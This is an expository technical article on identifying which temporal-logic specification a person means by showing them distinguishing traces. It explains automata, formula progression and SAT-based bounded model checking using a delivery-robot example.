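# Distinguishing traces: using model checkers and SAT solvers to ask people which temporal specification they mean

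## Candidate formulas, traces and the question put to a person

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about order in time, for instance that something always holds, or holds until something else happens. Engineers write LTL formulas to specify what a program, circuit or robot must do. Software can then check a design against the formula, monitor a running system for violations, or work out a plan that satisfies it. This is only useful if the formula means what the person who asked for it intended, and it is easy to write one that doesn't. One remedy is to take two formulas that both fit what the person has said or shown, have a program construct a behaviour that one allows and the other forbids, and ask the person whether that behaviour is acceptable.

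Suppose the owner of a delivery robot says: "After a pickup, make a delivery." Let p stand for "the robot picks up an object" and d for "the robot makes a delivery". The instruction has at least two readings:

- A = G(p → F d): a delivery follows every pickup.
- B = G(p → X(¬p U d)): a delivery follows every pickup at some later step, with no other pickup in between.

Suppose the robot picks up one item, then another, and then makes a delivery. A allows this and B forbids it. If the owner accepts this behaviour, B is not what they meant, and if they reject it, A is not what they meant. The owner can answer without knowing any logic. The example comes from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), where B is the intended formula and A formalizes a hint that the user gives along the way.

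### What the symbols mean

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step, like p and d. A trace is a sequence of steps, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. The behaviour above is the trace {p}; {p}; {d}, and ∅ stands for a step at which neither proposition is true. Number the steps from 0. A trace satisfies a formula (equivalently, the formula accepts the trace) if the formula is true at step 0, under these rules:

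- X φ, "next", is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ, "until", is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ, "eventually", is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ, "always", is true at step i if φ is true at step i and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

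The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, so p → F d can fail only at a step where p is true. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies both A and B.

On {p}; {p}; {d}, A has two pickups to check, at steps 0 and 1, and the delivery at step 2 serves for both. B fails at step 0 already. The pickup there requires ¬p U d to be true at step 1, so that either a delivery happens at step 1 or the robot refrains from pickups from step 1 until one does. Step 1 holds a pickup and no delivery. (The final delivery matters, even though B has failed before the robot gets to it. Without it the trace would be {p}; {p}, which A rejects too, and the owner's answer would not separate the two.)

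A and B also disagree on a shorter trace, the single step {p, d}, in which the robot picks up and delivers at once. A accepts it because "eventually" includes the present, while B rejects it because the X requires a delivery at a later step. Logically, this trace distinguishes the two formulas just as well as the longer one. But the owner would be answering whether a pickup and a delivery can coincide, which has nothing to do with carrying two parcels at a time.

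### Finite and infinite traces

LTL is classically interpreted over infinite traces, which suit systems that run indefinitely. Finite traces are often more natural for robot tasks and recorded examples, and the logic over them is called LTLf. The usual reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax stays the same, but the step j that "until" requires must now lie within the trace, and X φ is true at step i only if there is a step i + 1 and φ is true there, so X φ is false at the last step for every φ.

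One effect is that X ¬d and ¬X d are no longer equivalent. At the last step, X ¬d ("there is a next step, and it has no delivery") is false, while ¬X d ("it is not the case that there is a next step with a delivery") is true. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, defined as ¬X¬φ, which lecture slides by Patrizi gloss as "if next step exists then at next step φ holds". In the delivery robot example, the trace {p}, a pickup and then nothing more, violates B but would satisfy it if weak next replaced X. The owner has probably never thought about this choice of operator, but it determines whether the robot may end its shift with a parcel on board.

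Larger shifts in meaning happen too. Over infinite traces, GF φ means that φ is true infinitely often, and FG φ means that φ is true from some point on forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over finite traces both formulas mean that φ is true at the last step. If someone wants the robot to "keep returning to the charger" and gets a GF formula over finite traces, the formula only requires the robot to be at the charger at the last step.

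A program can't display every step of an infinite trace, but it can display a lasso, which is a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats for ever. The trace {p}; {p}; {d} followed by ∅ for ever is a lasso, and it separates A from B over infinite traces. A robot that keeps picking things up and never delivers violates A, but no finite beginning of that behaviour is enough to show the violation, because a delivery could still come. A person judging a lasso therefore has to consider the endless repetition as well as the steps on the screen.

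### Where several candidates come from

A candidate formula is one that fits everything the person has said or shown so far, and there is nearly always more than one. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods that learn LTL formulas from examples, call a formula consistent with a set of examples if every desired trace satisfies it and every undesired trace violates it. This requirement is weak. If all the examples are desired, the formula "true", which accepts every trace, is the smallest consistent formula. Undesired examples would help, but they are hard to get from people. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, observe that users can easily show a robot doing a task but are confused when asked to show how not to do it.

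Their tool, LtlTalk, works from one demonstration and one English command. It gets its undesired examples by assuming that no shorter beginning of the demonstration would have done the task and that no action in it was superfluous. In the worked example, a user tells a simulated robot on a grid of wet and dry tiles to take one red item from square (7, 4), and steers it there to show what is meant. The four resulting candidates are that the robot should eventually pick one red item at that square, or one item of any colour, or every red item there, or that it should pass over a wet tile before picking the red items. For a human reader, the English command almost settles which one the user means, but LtlTalk had no rule yet for parsing it.

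The user's answers to two questions determined which formula was meant. LtlTalk first showed the robot picking up a single green triangle at (7, 4) in a different world. The user rejected this, which ruled out "one item of any colour". LtlTalk then showed the robot reaching the square over dry tiles only and taking one of two red items. The user approved, which ruled out "every red item" and the candidate that required a detour over a wet tile.

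People misread LTL, so a user asked to choose among the four printed formulas might choose the wrong one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of misconceptions about the language, reports three written surveys and a round of talk-aloud sessions, conducted over two years with both researchers and learners. The tasks were translating LTL into English, translating English into LTL, and matching formulas to particular traces, the last to distinguish confusion about notation from confusion about meaning. Experts also make mistakes. The paper by De Giacomo and Vardi gives the correct formal definition of φ U ψ but swaps the two arguments when explaining it in words. Gavran's *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* (2022) lists the ease of making such mistakes among the important reasons why engineers do not commonly use LTL. Asking users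 about behaviours avoids the problem of misread formulas, but it leaves open how reliably people judge behaviours.

### The query loop

Suppose the robot's owner has demonstrated a single delivery, {p}; {d}, and a program has five candidate formulas. The table shows whether each formula holds on the demonstration and on four other traces.

| Formula | In words | {p}; {d} | {p}; {p}; {d} | {p}; ∅; {d} | {p, d} | ∅ |
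|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d | a delivery happens at some point | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| A = G(p → F d) | every pickup has a delivery at the same step or later | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| G(p → F X d) | every pickup has a delivery at a later step | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) | the same, with no other pickup in between | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
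| G(p → X d) | every pickup has a delivery at the very next step | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

All five formulas accept the demonstration, so all five are candidates. The program picks two of them, say A and B, and searches for a distinguishing trace, which one accepts and the other rejects. It finds {p}; {p}; {d}, which A accepts and B rejects. The owner calls this trace unacceptable, which eliminates A. The program can also check the other formulas against this answer without asking the owner again. F d and G(p → F X d) both accept the trace, so they are eliminated too. B and G(p → X d) remain. They disagree on {p}; ∅; {d}, where the robot takes a step to get to its destination. The owner finds this trace acceptable, so only B remains.

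The version space is the set of candidate formulas consistent with every answer so far, and each round shrinks it. Exactly one of the two formulas being compared is true on the trace, so either answer removes one of them. If the search shows that no distinguishing trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops one without asking the person. It stops when it can find no trace that distinguishes its current formula from any other remaining one.

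B accepts every trace that G(p → X d) accepts, and every trace that B accepts satisfies both G(p → F X d) and A. An owner who means B must therefore approve at least one trace to rule out G(p → X d), which is stricter, and reject at least one to rule out G(p → F X d) and A, which are looser.

Nobody normally hands the program a list of five. The learner that Roy and Huang describe goes through all formulas up to a given size. In their run of the delivery example it started from two labelled traces, {p}; {d} as acceptable and {p, d} as unacceptable. The second label had already ruled out A, and {p}; {p}; {d} came up later to separate B from G(p → F X d). The learner arrived at B after 16 labelled traces, counting the initial two, or 20 if it got no hint. (The "user" in that run was a program that knew the answer.)

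In learning theory, the teacher is whoever answers the questions in such a loop: a person, a program that knows the target formula, or a language model. In a membership query, the teacher judges whether one given trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the teacher judges whether a proposed formula is exactly right and, if it is not, must supply a counterexample, a trace on which the formula gives the wrong verdict. L*, Dana Angluin's classic algorithm for learning finite automata, uses both. Roy and Huang leave out equivalence queries because a user who cannot write the formula cannot be expected to certify it either. Distinguishing traces make this possible, because a program compares the formulas with one another and the person sees only traces.

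Several kinds of program can do the comparing. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and a temporal formula, and either establishes that every behaviour of the system satisfies the formula or returns one that does not. A SAT solver looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. An SMT solver does the same where the variables may also be numbers or other data. Some solvers also take soft constraints, conditions that the solver tries to meet but may break at a stated cost. To separate A from B, a program asks for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A, translated into whatever form the solver can handle, and the particular trace that comes back is called a witness. (In this case only A ∧ ¬B can have one, since every trace that satisfies B satisfies A.)

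### From program inputs to whole behaviours

The idea comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, and predates its use on temporal logic. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues introduced it in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010). In one application, they rebuilt fragments of deliberately obfuscated malware as short, clean programs without loops, using a fixed library of components. Their only specification was the obfuscated program itself. It was hard to analyse but easy to run, so they used it as an oracle that returns the right output for any input they give it.

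*Sciduction* (2012) describes the procedure, which starts with one or more random inputs and the oracle's outputs for them. An SMT solver finds a program that agrees with all of these examples, then a second program that also agrees with them and a distinguishing input on which the two programs differ. The method adds the oracle's output for this input to the examples and repeats the search until no such second program exists. It recovered a routine that multiplies by 45 and another that swaps two network addresses, each in under half a second.

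Jha and Seshia (2017) later included this in a general theory in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. Their "distinguishing input query" is a request, given a candidate and the examples so far, for a rival candidate and an example that separates the two. They note that such queries help when checking a candidate against the full specification is too hard. That check was computationally too hard for malware, and it is too hard for a robot because the full specification exists only in its owner's head.

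*Sciduction* already notes in a footnote that the oracle may be a human user in end-user programming, and Jha and Seshia allow an example to be an entire input-output trace of a system that keeps interacting with its surroundings. The delivery robot is therefore formally just another instance, although a good deal changes in practice.

A yes or no on a distinguishing trace carries less information than an oracle's output. An output can refute both of the programs under comparison, but a yes or no is always consistent with one of the two formulas, even if both are wrong. It also leaves out the owner's reason. Suppose the owner rejected {p}; {p}; {d} because two parcels went in and only one delivery came out. None of the five formulas in the table counts anything, but B fits both this rejection and the approval of {p}; ∅; {d}, and the loop ends on B. The loop never shows the owner {p}; {p};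 {d}; {d}, which this owner would accept and B forbids. *Sciduction* states the corresponding limit for programs: the result is guaranteed correct only if the component library can express the right program. Otherwise the procedure may report failure or return a wrong program that fits every example seen.

Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly, which is reasonable when the oracle is a program one can run. A person may misjudge a trace, and in the loop as described, a single wrong answer can permanently remove the intended formula. Neider and Roy describe a method for noisy examples that offers some protection. It treats agreement with the labels as a soft constraint, so the solver looks for a small formula that contradicts as few labels as possible. The loop can then no longer eliminate a formula for disagreeing with one answer, because that formula may still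 be the right one.

The last difference is that a person has to understand the question. An obfuscated program will process any string of bits, however strange, but a person has to read the several steps of a trace, keep them in mind and be able to imagine them happening. A solver accepts any witness, and it may well return {p, d} because that is the shortest. An owner whose robot needs a minute to cross the room may not know how to answer, since p and d hold in the same step.

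## Searching for a disagreement with automata and formula progression

A program can determine whether two LTLf formulas disagree on any trace, even though there are infinitely many traces. The textbook method turns each formula into an automaton. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, including a starting state and some accepting states. Each step of a trace moves the DFA from its current state to exactly one next state, and the DFA accepts the trace if the last step leaves it in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

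### Comparing two automata

For A = G(p → F d), one of the two readings of the delivery instruction, an automaton needs only two states: "clear", which is accepting, and "owed", which is not. The step {p} leads from clear to owed, and any step containing d leads back to clear.

B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) needs a third state, "broken", for traces in which a second pickup came before the delivery. No later step leads out of it. The step {p, d} also has a different effect here. It leads to owed, because a delivery comes too early to satisfy a pickup in the same step.

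Now run both automata on the same trace. The state of the combined machine, called the product, is a pair with one state from each automaton. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, use a product whose accepting pairs are those where both components accept, which gives the traces that satisfy both formulas. For finding disagreements, Roy and Huang make a pair accepting when exactly one component is. This is the symmetric-difference automaton, and it accepts the distinguishing traces and nothing else. For A and B it looks like this, with A's state first in each pair:

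| Pair | If the trace ends here | ∅ | {p} | {d} | {p, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, clear (start) | both accept | clear, clear | owed, owed | clear, clear | clear, owed |
| owed, owed | both reject | owed, owed | owed, broken | clear, clear | clear, owed |
| clear, owed | only A accepts | clear, owed | owed, broken | clear, clear | clear, owed |
| owed, broken | both reject | owed, broken | owed, broken | clear, broken | clear, broken |
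| clear, broken | only A accepts | clear, broken | owed, broken | clear, broken | clear, broken |

A breadth-first search tries all traces of one step before any of two steps, and so on, so the first distinguishing trace it finds is a shortest one. Here it stops after a single step, at {p, d}. That is the trace about simultaneous pickup and delivery that the robot's owner may not know how to answer. If the robot cannot do both in one step, we can delete the last column, and the shortest remaining route to a disagreement is {p}; {p}; {d}. (The general way to impose such restrictions is to add the state of the environment to the pair.)

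The search also yields proofs. The pair "owed, clear" would mean that B accepts and A rejects, but no sequence of steps reaches it. Every trace that satisfies B therefore satisfies A, and five rows are enough to prove this for infinitely many traces. If the search reaches no accepting pair at all, the product is empty and the two formulas are equivalent, so the program can drop one of them without asking anyone.

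*Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) describes the two common ways tools build the DFAs. The first translates the formula into first-order logic and then runs MONA, a program that converts logical formulas into automata. The second translates the formula into an equivalent one over infinite traces, builds an automaton for that, and derives the DFA from it.

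### Rewriting the formulas step by step

Building two whole automata is wasteful if the formulas already disagree after two steps. Roy and Huang therefore use formula progression by default, a technique that came out of research on planning. After each step of the trace, the program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Write φ′ for the result of progressing φ through the current step. The main rules are:

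- A proposition becomes true if it is in the step and false otherwise.
- φ ∧ ψ becomes φ′ ∧ ψ′, and φ ∨ ψ becomes φ′ ∨ ψ′.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)). Either ψ has just come true, or φ has and the whole requirement carries over.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, and G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- X φ becomes φ ∧ F true.

The last rule needs "F true" for finite traces, where it holds exactly when at least one more step follows. Without it, X G d would turn into G d at the last step of a trace. G d holds trivially when no steps are left, so X G d would wrongly count as true there.

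When the trace ends, the program evaluates the remaining formula on the empty trace. This end value is 1 for true, negated propositions, and G and weak next formulas. It is 0 for false, plain propositions, and X, U and F formulas. A conjunction takes the minimum of its parts' values, and a disjunction takes the maximum.

Roy and Huang illustrate the method with φ = a U b and ψ = F b. Both require b at some point, but φ also requires a at every step before that. The search starts from the pair (a U b, F b), whose end values are both 0, and tries the four possible steps.

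- {b} and {a, b} both lead to (true, true). The two formulas can never differ from here on, so the search drops this pair.
- {a} leads back to (a U b, F b), which the search has already seen.
- ∅ leads to (false, F b). The first formula is beyond rescue and the second is still waiting. Both end values are 0, so this is not yet a disagreement.

From (false, F b), reading another ∅ or an {a} leaves the pair unchanged, but reading {b} leads to (false, true), with end values 0 and 1. The search returns ∅; {b}. No shorter trace distinguishes the formulas, since on a single step both require only b. The search stores three pairs in all.

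The formulas (a U b) U a and b U a have no disagreement, though few people would see this from reading them. *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, a tutorial for the widely used automata library Spot, gives them as its example of two equivalent formulas over infinite traces, and they are also equivalent over finite ones. In progression, any step containing a turns both formulas into true, ∅ turns both into false, and {b} leaves both unchanged. The search therefore has no other pair to examine after the first, which proves the formulas equivalent.

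Progressed formulas correspond to states of the automaton. After {p}, A becomes F d ∧ A, which is the state "owed" written as a requirement. After a second {p}, the progression rules alone give F d ∧ F d ∧ A, and the formula would keep growing with every pickup, so the search might never end. Roy and Huang prevent this by storing each formula as a set of clauses, which removes duplicates and leaves only finitely many formulas to reach. The method can still treat two equivalent formulas as different because they are written differently, which makes the search longer but not wrong. A minimized automaton does not have this problem. De Giacomo and colleagues show that progression can make a formula exponentially larger, but the progressed formula's minimal automaton is never larger than the original formula's, because reading part of a trace only changes the starting state.

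### What the correctness lemma guarantees

Roy and Huang prove that, for any two LTLf formulas, both methods terminate and return a trace if and only if a distinguishing trace exists. Every returned trace distinguishes the formulas, and the answer "none" means that the formulas are equivalent over all finite traces. The progression search returns a shortest distinguishing trace, choosing the first in a fixed ordering of the steps if there are several.

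The proof uses one invariant. If a trace u leads to a pair of formulas, then any continuation v satisfies the first formula exactly when u followed by v satisfies φ, and satisfies the second exactly when u followed by v satisfies ψ. When v is empty, this means that if the two formulas have different end values, φ and ψ disagree on u. If the two formulas are identical, φ and ψ agree on every extension of u, so the search can drop the pair without missing a disagreement. Because the search is breadth-first, the first disagreement it finds is as short as possible.

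The lemma assumes unlimited time and memory, but the program stops after 100,000 pairs and reports a failure, which must not count as a proof of equivalence. As a shortcut, before progression it scans a fixed pool of all traces up to a certain length, shortest first. That length is the largest that keeps the pool to at most 5,000 traces. With two propositions, as in the delivery example, the pool covers all traces of up to five steps. With ten propositions it would cover only one-step traces, because there are already 1,024 of those.

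The shortest distinguishing trace can even be empty. On a finite trace with at least one step, GF p and FG p are both true exactly when p holds at the last step. Roy and Huang also allow the trace with no steps. There GF p is true, because there is no step at which F p could fail, and FG p is false, because there is no step at which G p could hold. The search therefore returns the empty trace. It does distinguish the formulas, but the owner would have to decide whether a robot behaved acceptably in a trace with no steps.

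### Infinite traces and ordinary model checkers

Progression works over infinite traces too. *Lost in Translation* (2022) calls the rewritten formulas derivatives and gives the same invariant for them. But an infinite trace has no point at which to take an end value, which creates a problem with "until" and "eventually". F d becomes F d again after every step without a delivery, so a run that postpones the delivery for ever breaks no rule at any step, even though it violates F d. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *SAT-Based Explicit LTL Reasoning*, call such an "until" stuck, and prove that a run yields a satisfying trace if none of its "until" formulas is stuck.

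Büchi automata build this condition into their definition of acceptance. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace passes through accepting states infinitely often. Because the automaton has finitely many states, such a run must visit at least one accepting state infinitely often. A program therefore looks for an accepting state that can be reached from the start and then reached again from itself. The path to that state is the beginning of a lasso, and the path back to it is the loop.

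Spot compares two formulas f and g by building four automata, for f, ¬f, g and ¬g. It then checks whether the product of f with ¬g and the product of g with ¬f are both empty. Spot negates the formulas because this adds only one symbol to each, while turning a Büchi automaton into one that accepts the opposite traces takes a lot of computation. For A and B, the product of B with ¬A is empty, but the product of A with ¬B accepts the trace {p}; {p}; {d} followed by ∅ for ever.

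Some pairs of formulas differ only over infinite traces. *LTLf Satisfiability Checking*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, discusses GF a ∧ GF ¬a. The endless alternation of {a} and ∅ satisfies this formula, but no finite trace of one or more steps can. Since GF ¬a is the negation of FG a, a trace separates GF a from FG a exactly when it satisfies this formula. A person can therefore say which of the two they mean only if the program shows them a lasso.

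An ordinary model checker can decide whether two formulas differ, and find a trace that distinguishes them, without any special code for comparing formulas. Rozier and Vardi, in *Symbolic LTL Compilation for Model Checking*, start from a universal model, which contains every possible trace over the given propositions. In practice, this model has one true/false variable per proposition and no constraint on how the variables change. A formula is satisfiable exactly when the universal model fails to satisfy its negation, and the model checker's counterexample is then a trace that satisfies the formula. To compare φ with ψ, one checks φ ↔ ψ on the universal model. If the check succeeds, the formulas are equivalent, and if it fails, the counterexample is a distinguishing trace.

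Checking G(φ ↔ ψ) instead gives the same yes or no, but the counterexample may be a trace on which φ and ψ agree at step 0 and differ only when evaluated from some later step. A person's judgment of the whole trace would then not distinguish the two formulas.

An LTL model checker can handle finite traces through De Giacomo and Vardi's reduction of LTLf to LTL, which adds a proposition, Tail, that is true from step 0 to the end of the finite trace and false afterwards. The translation turns X φ into X(Tail ∧ φ), and requires the right side of "until" to become true while Tail still holds. (Their printed rule for "until" leaves its left side untranslated, which makes the translation incorrect if that side contains one "next" inside another.) With both formulas translated and Tail constrained in this way, the model checker returns a lasso, and the steps where Tail is true are the finite trace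 to show. This method searches for a loop that a finite trace doesn't need, and Li and colleagues obtained a considerable speed-up by searching for finite traces directly.

Breadth-first progression guarantees a shortest trace, but the reduction to model checking does not. In a teaching demonstration, Spot (2026) can list accepted lassos within chosen limits on the length of the beginning and the loop, so a program could look for short ones first. The printed list contains the same infinite trace in several forms, for instance with its loop written once and then twice, so a program that compared lassos as text could ask a person the same question twice.

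### Worst-case cost and small formulas

In the worst case, the number of states in a DFA is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Suppose that after every delivery the trace records the address in n binary digits, and that a formula requires the last address to be one the robot has delivered to before. The formula can be written with on the order of n² symbols. But a DFA reads the trace from left to right, so it needs a different state for every set of addresses that may have occurred so far. There are 2ⁿ addresses and hence 2^(2ⁿ) sets, a number with more than 300 digits when n = 10.

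A nondeterministic automaton may have several moves on the same step, and it accepts if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. One of its moves can single out an earlier address as the one that will come up again, after which the state has to record only that address. This is why the 2019 paper on compositional reasoning puts the size of nondeterministic automata at a single exponential. These automata don't work in the symmetric-difference product as described above, because one failed run does not show that the automaton rejects a trace, but they do work if the program searches separately for a trace of φ ∧ ¬ψ and one of ψ ∧ ¬φ, as Spot does for infinite traces.

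Checking equivalence is therefore easier than the size of the DFAs suggests. De Giacomo and Vardi, building on a 1985 result by Sistla and Clarke for infinite traces, show that LTLf satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTL. An algorithm can decide it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, by generating the nondeterministic automaton piece by piece during the search. No such memory bound holds for building the deterministic automaton. For LTL, *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives the complexity of that translation as 2EXPTIME-complete, which means doubly exponential time.

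PSPACE-complete problems are still hard. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the lower bound by writing planning problems as formulas that specify the initial situation, the effects of each action and the goal, so that a satisfying trace is a plan. Finding a trace that distinguishes such a formula from "false" therefore means finding a plan. The trace can also be too long for anyone to judge. For example, a fairly small formula can make ten propositions act as the digits of a binary counter that starts at zero, and require that all ten are eventually true together. Its shortest satisfying trace has 1,024 steps.

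Candidate formulas in a query loop are rarely like this. For a U b against F b, Roy and Huang's general bound allows 2⁴⁸ pairs, about 280 trillion, but the search stored only three. De Giacomo and colleagues call the doubly exponential blow-up rare in practice, and *DeepDFA* (2026), which builds LTLf automata into neural networks, likewise describes the automata as often quite small. The search also stops as soon as it finds a disagreement, however many pairs remain. *LTL satisfiability checking revisited* reports the corresponding effect over infinite traces, where its method of inspecting the formula directly is particularly fast when a satisfying trace exists. The slow cases tend to be large equivalent formulas, because the search has to check every reachable pair to establish that they are equivalent.

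The traces get longer as the loop goes on, since the remaining candidates agree on every trace the person has already judged. In the delivery example, once the owner has rejected {p, d}, the closest remaining candidate to B may be G(p → F X d). The shortest traces that separate those two formulas have three steps, such as {p}; {p}; {d}.

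## Bounded model checking with SAT and SMT solvers

With ten propositions, the progression search may have to try all 1,024 possible steps from each pair of formulas it stores. A SAT solver avoids listing these steps. It takes one true/false variable for each proposition at each step, plus a set of conditions, and searches for values that meet all the conditions. But the number of variables depends on the length of the trace, so the program has to fix a length, try it, and move on to a longer one if there is no solution.

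Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) introduced bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Model checkers of the time stored large sets of states in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which often outgrew the available memory. The paper reports tests on a deliberately broken mutual-exclusion circuit in twelve sizes. Two SAT-based tools found the error within about a second at every size, while the better of two BDD-based checkers needed 14 seconds for the smallest circuit and almost 24 minutes for the largest.

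A model checker also has to encode the system, with conditions on the first state and on which states may follow each state. Comparing two formulas doesn't require this encoding, as long as any state may follow any other.

### Translating the two formulas

Take finite traces first. To find a trace that A = G(p → F d) accepts and B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) rejects, the program creates the variables pᵢ and dᵢ for every step i. It also creates one variable per step for each subformula, which is true exactly when the subformula is true at that step. The meaning of each operator gives the conditions that link them:

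| Variable | Stands for | Before the last step | At the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | F d | eᵢ ↔ dᵢ ∨ eᵢ₊₁ | e ↔ d |
| a | A | aᵢ ↔ (¬pᵢ ∨ eᵢ) ∧ aᵢ₊₁ | a ↔ ¬p ∨ e |
| u | ¬p U d | uᵢ ↔ dᵢ ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ uᵢ₊₁) | u ↔ d |
| x | X(¬p U d) | xᵢ ↔ uᵢ₊₁ | x is false |
| b | B | bᵢ ↔ (¬pᵢ ∨ xᵢ) ∧ bᵢ₊₁ | b ↔ ¬p ∨ x |

(To save space, the rows for a and b absorb the two implications. A mechanical translation would give each implication its own variable.)

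SAT solvers take clauses as input, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The condition e₀ ↔ d₀ ∨ e₁ becomes the three clauses ¬d₀ ∨ e₀, ¬e₁ ∨ e₀, and ¬e₀ ∨ d₀ ∨ e₁. Two more clauses, a₀ and ¬b₀, encode the question itself by requiring A to be true and B to be false at the start of the trace. If the solver finds a solution, its values for pᵢ and dᵢ are the distinguishing trace.

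A program can also search in both directions at once by requiring only that a₀ and b₀ differ, as Gavran and colleagues do in LtlTalk. Searching each direction separately gives more information, because a proof that one direction has no solution at any length shows that one formula implies the other.

### Working the pair by hand

At length 1, step 0 is also the last step, so x₀ is false. B can then be false only if p₀ is true. With p₀ true, A requires e₀ and hence d₀. The only solution is {p, d}, the simultaneous pickup and delivery that the breadth-first search also found first.

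If the robot cannot do both at once, we add the clause ¬pᵢ ∨ ¬dᵢ for every step. Length 1 no longer has a solution, because p₀ and d₀ would both have to be true.

At length 2, a pickup at step 1 is impossible because A would require a delivery at the same step, which the new clause forbids. So p₁ is false and b₁ is true. Then b₀ can be false only if p₀ is true and x₀ is false, which makes u₁ and therefore d₁ false. But with a pickup at step 0, A requires a delivery at step 0 or step 1. The new clause rules out a delivery at step 0, and d₁ is false, so there is no solution.

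At length 3, the last two steps obey the same conditions as a whole trace of length 2. So a₁ cannot be true while b₁ is false. Since a₀ requires a₁, b₁ must be true as well. Then b₀ can be false only if p₀ is true and u₁ is false, and u₁ can be false only if d₁ is false. The pickup at step 0 still needs a delivery, and only step 2 is left for it. With d₂ true, u₂ is true, so the only way to keep u₁ false is a pickup at step 1. This leaves exactly one solution, {p}; {p}; {d}:

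| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
| d | false | false | true |
| e (F d) | true | true | true |
| a (A) | true | true | true |
| u (¬p U d) | false | false | true |
| x (X(¬p U d)) | false | true | false |
| b (B) | false | true | true |

For the opposite direction, the program replaces the last two clauses with b₀ and ¬a₀, and there is no solution at any length. If a₀ is false, there is some step i with a pickup at which eᵢ is false. The conditions for e then make d false at step i and every later step. At the last step, u equals d, so u is false. Working backwards, u is false at every step after i, because each of those steps has no delivery and u is false at the next step. So xᵢ is false (it is false anyway if i is the last step), and B fails at the pickup, which contradicts b₀.

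This argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a person sees at once that it covers all lengths. A SAT solver run on length 5 shows only that there is no solution of length 5.

### Adding a loop

An infinite trace needs a lasso. The program adds one loop variable per step and requires exactly one of them to be true. If the loop variable for step j is true, step j follows the last step, and everything from step j onwards repeats for ever. (In *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (2006), Biere, Heljanko and colleagues write the repeated state at both ends of the loop, so their lengths come out differently.)

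It is wrong to keep the conditions from the table and let the last step refer back to step j, so that e at the last step becomes d ∨ eⱼ, although this was proposed in the literature. For a single step {p} that loops to itself, the condition for F d becomes e₀ ↔ d₀ ∨ e₀. When d₀ is false, this still allows e₀ to be true, because the delivery is always due on the next round. The solver could then make A true for a robot that picks things up for ever and delivers nothing. B is correctly false, so the program would show the owner {p} repeated for ever as a distinguishing trace, although both formulas reject it.

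Biere, Heljanko and colleagues remove the circularity by evaluating each "until" on a second pass through the loop, with a second set of variables. They assume that the "until" is false at the end of this pass, so it can be true only if the required event happens inside the loop. For "always", they assume that the formula is true at the end, so it holds unless something in the loop makes it false. No variable then depends on itself, and the solver's choice of loop and of values for the propositions determines every other value.

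With the corrected conditions and no simultaneous pickup and delivery, the shortest lassos that separate A from B again have three steps, and there are five of them. Three have the steps {p}; {p}; {d} and differ only in which step they loop back to. If the loop goes back to step 0, the robot carries two parcels on every round. If it goes back to step 2, the robot makes deliveries forever without picking anything up again. The other two, {d}; {p}; {p} and {p}; {d}; {p}, both loop back to step 0 and show the two-parcel round from a different starting point. The clauses don't rank these lassos, so unless the program adds a preference, the owner may see any of the five.

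Model checkers for LTL also accept a finite prefix without a loop if it makes the formula true however the trace continues. A single delivery is enough for F d. A formula that starts with G never counts as true in this way, since it could still fail later. Under LTLf, by contrast, {p}; {p}; {d} satisfies A because the trace ends there. A program that works with finite traces must therefore use the last-step conditions in the table above or translate the formulas first.

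The number of clauses also matters. According to Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, the original encoding could grow with the cube of the bound, while theirs grows linearly. Their encoding also finds the shortest lassos for the operators used here. This is harder with operators that refer to the past, such as "since", because a past formula can have one value on the first round of the loop and another on later rounds, when more has happened. To guarantee a shortest lasso, the encoding then has to include several rounds, and its size can grow with the square of the formula's size.

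### Raising the bound

The program starts at length 1 and adds one step after each failure. The first trace it finds is a shortest one, since it has already ruled out every smaller length. Skipping from length 1 to 5 to 10 would require fewer calls to the solver, but the first trace found might not be a shortest one.

Much of the work done at one trace length can be reused at the next. When a SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that prevents it from repeating the choices that caused it. An incremental solver keeps these learned clauses when the bound rises, and Biere, Heljanko and colleagues found that this made solving much faster. But the solver can keep only clauses that do not depend on where the trace ends, because the old last step becomes an ordinary step with different conditions when the trace is extended.

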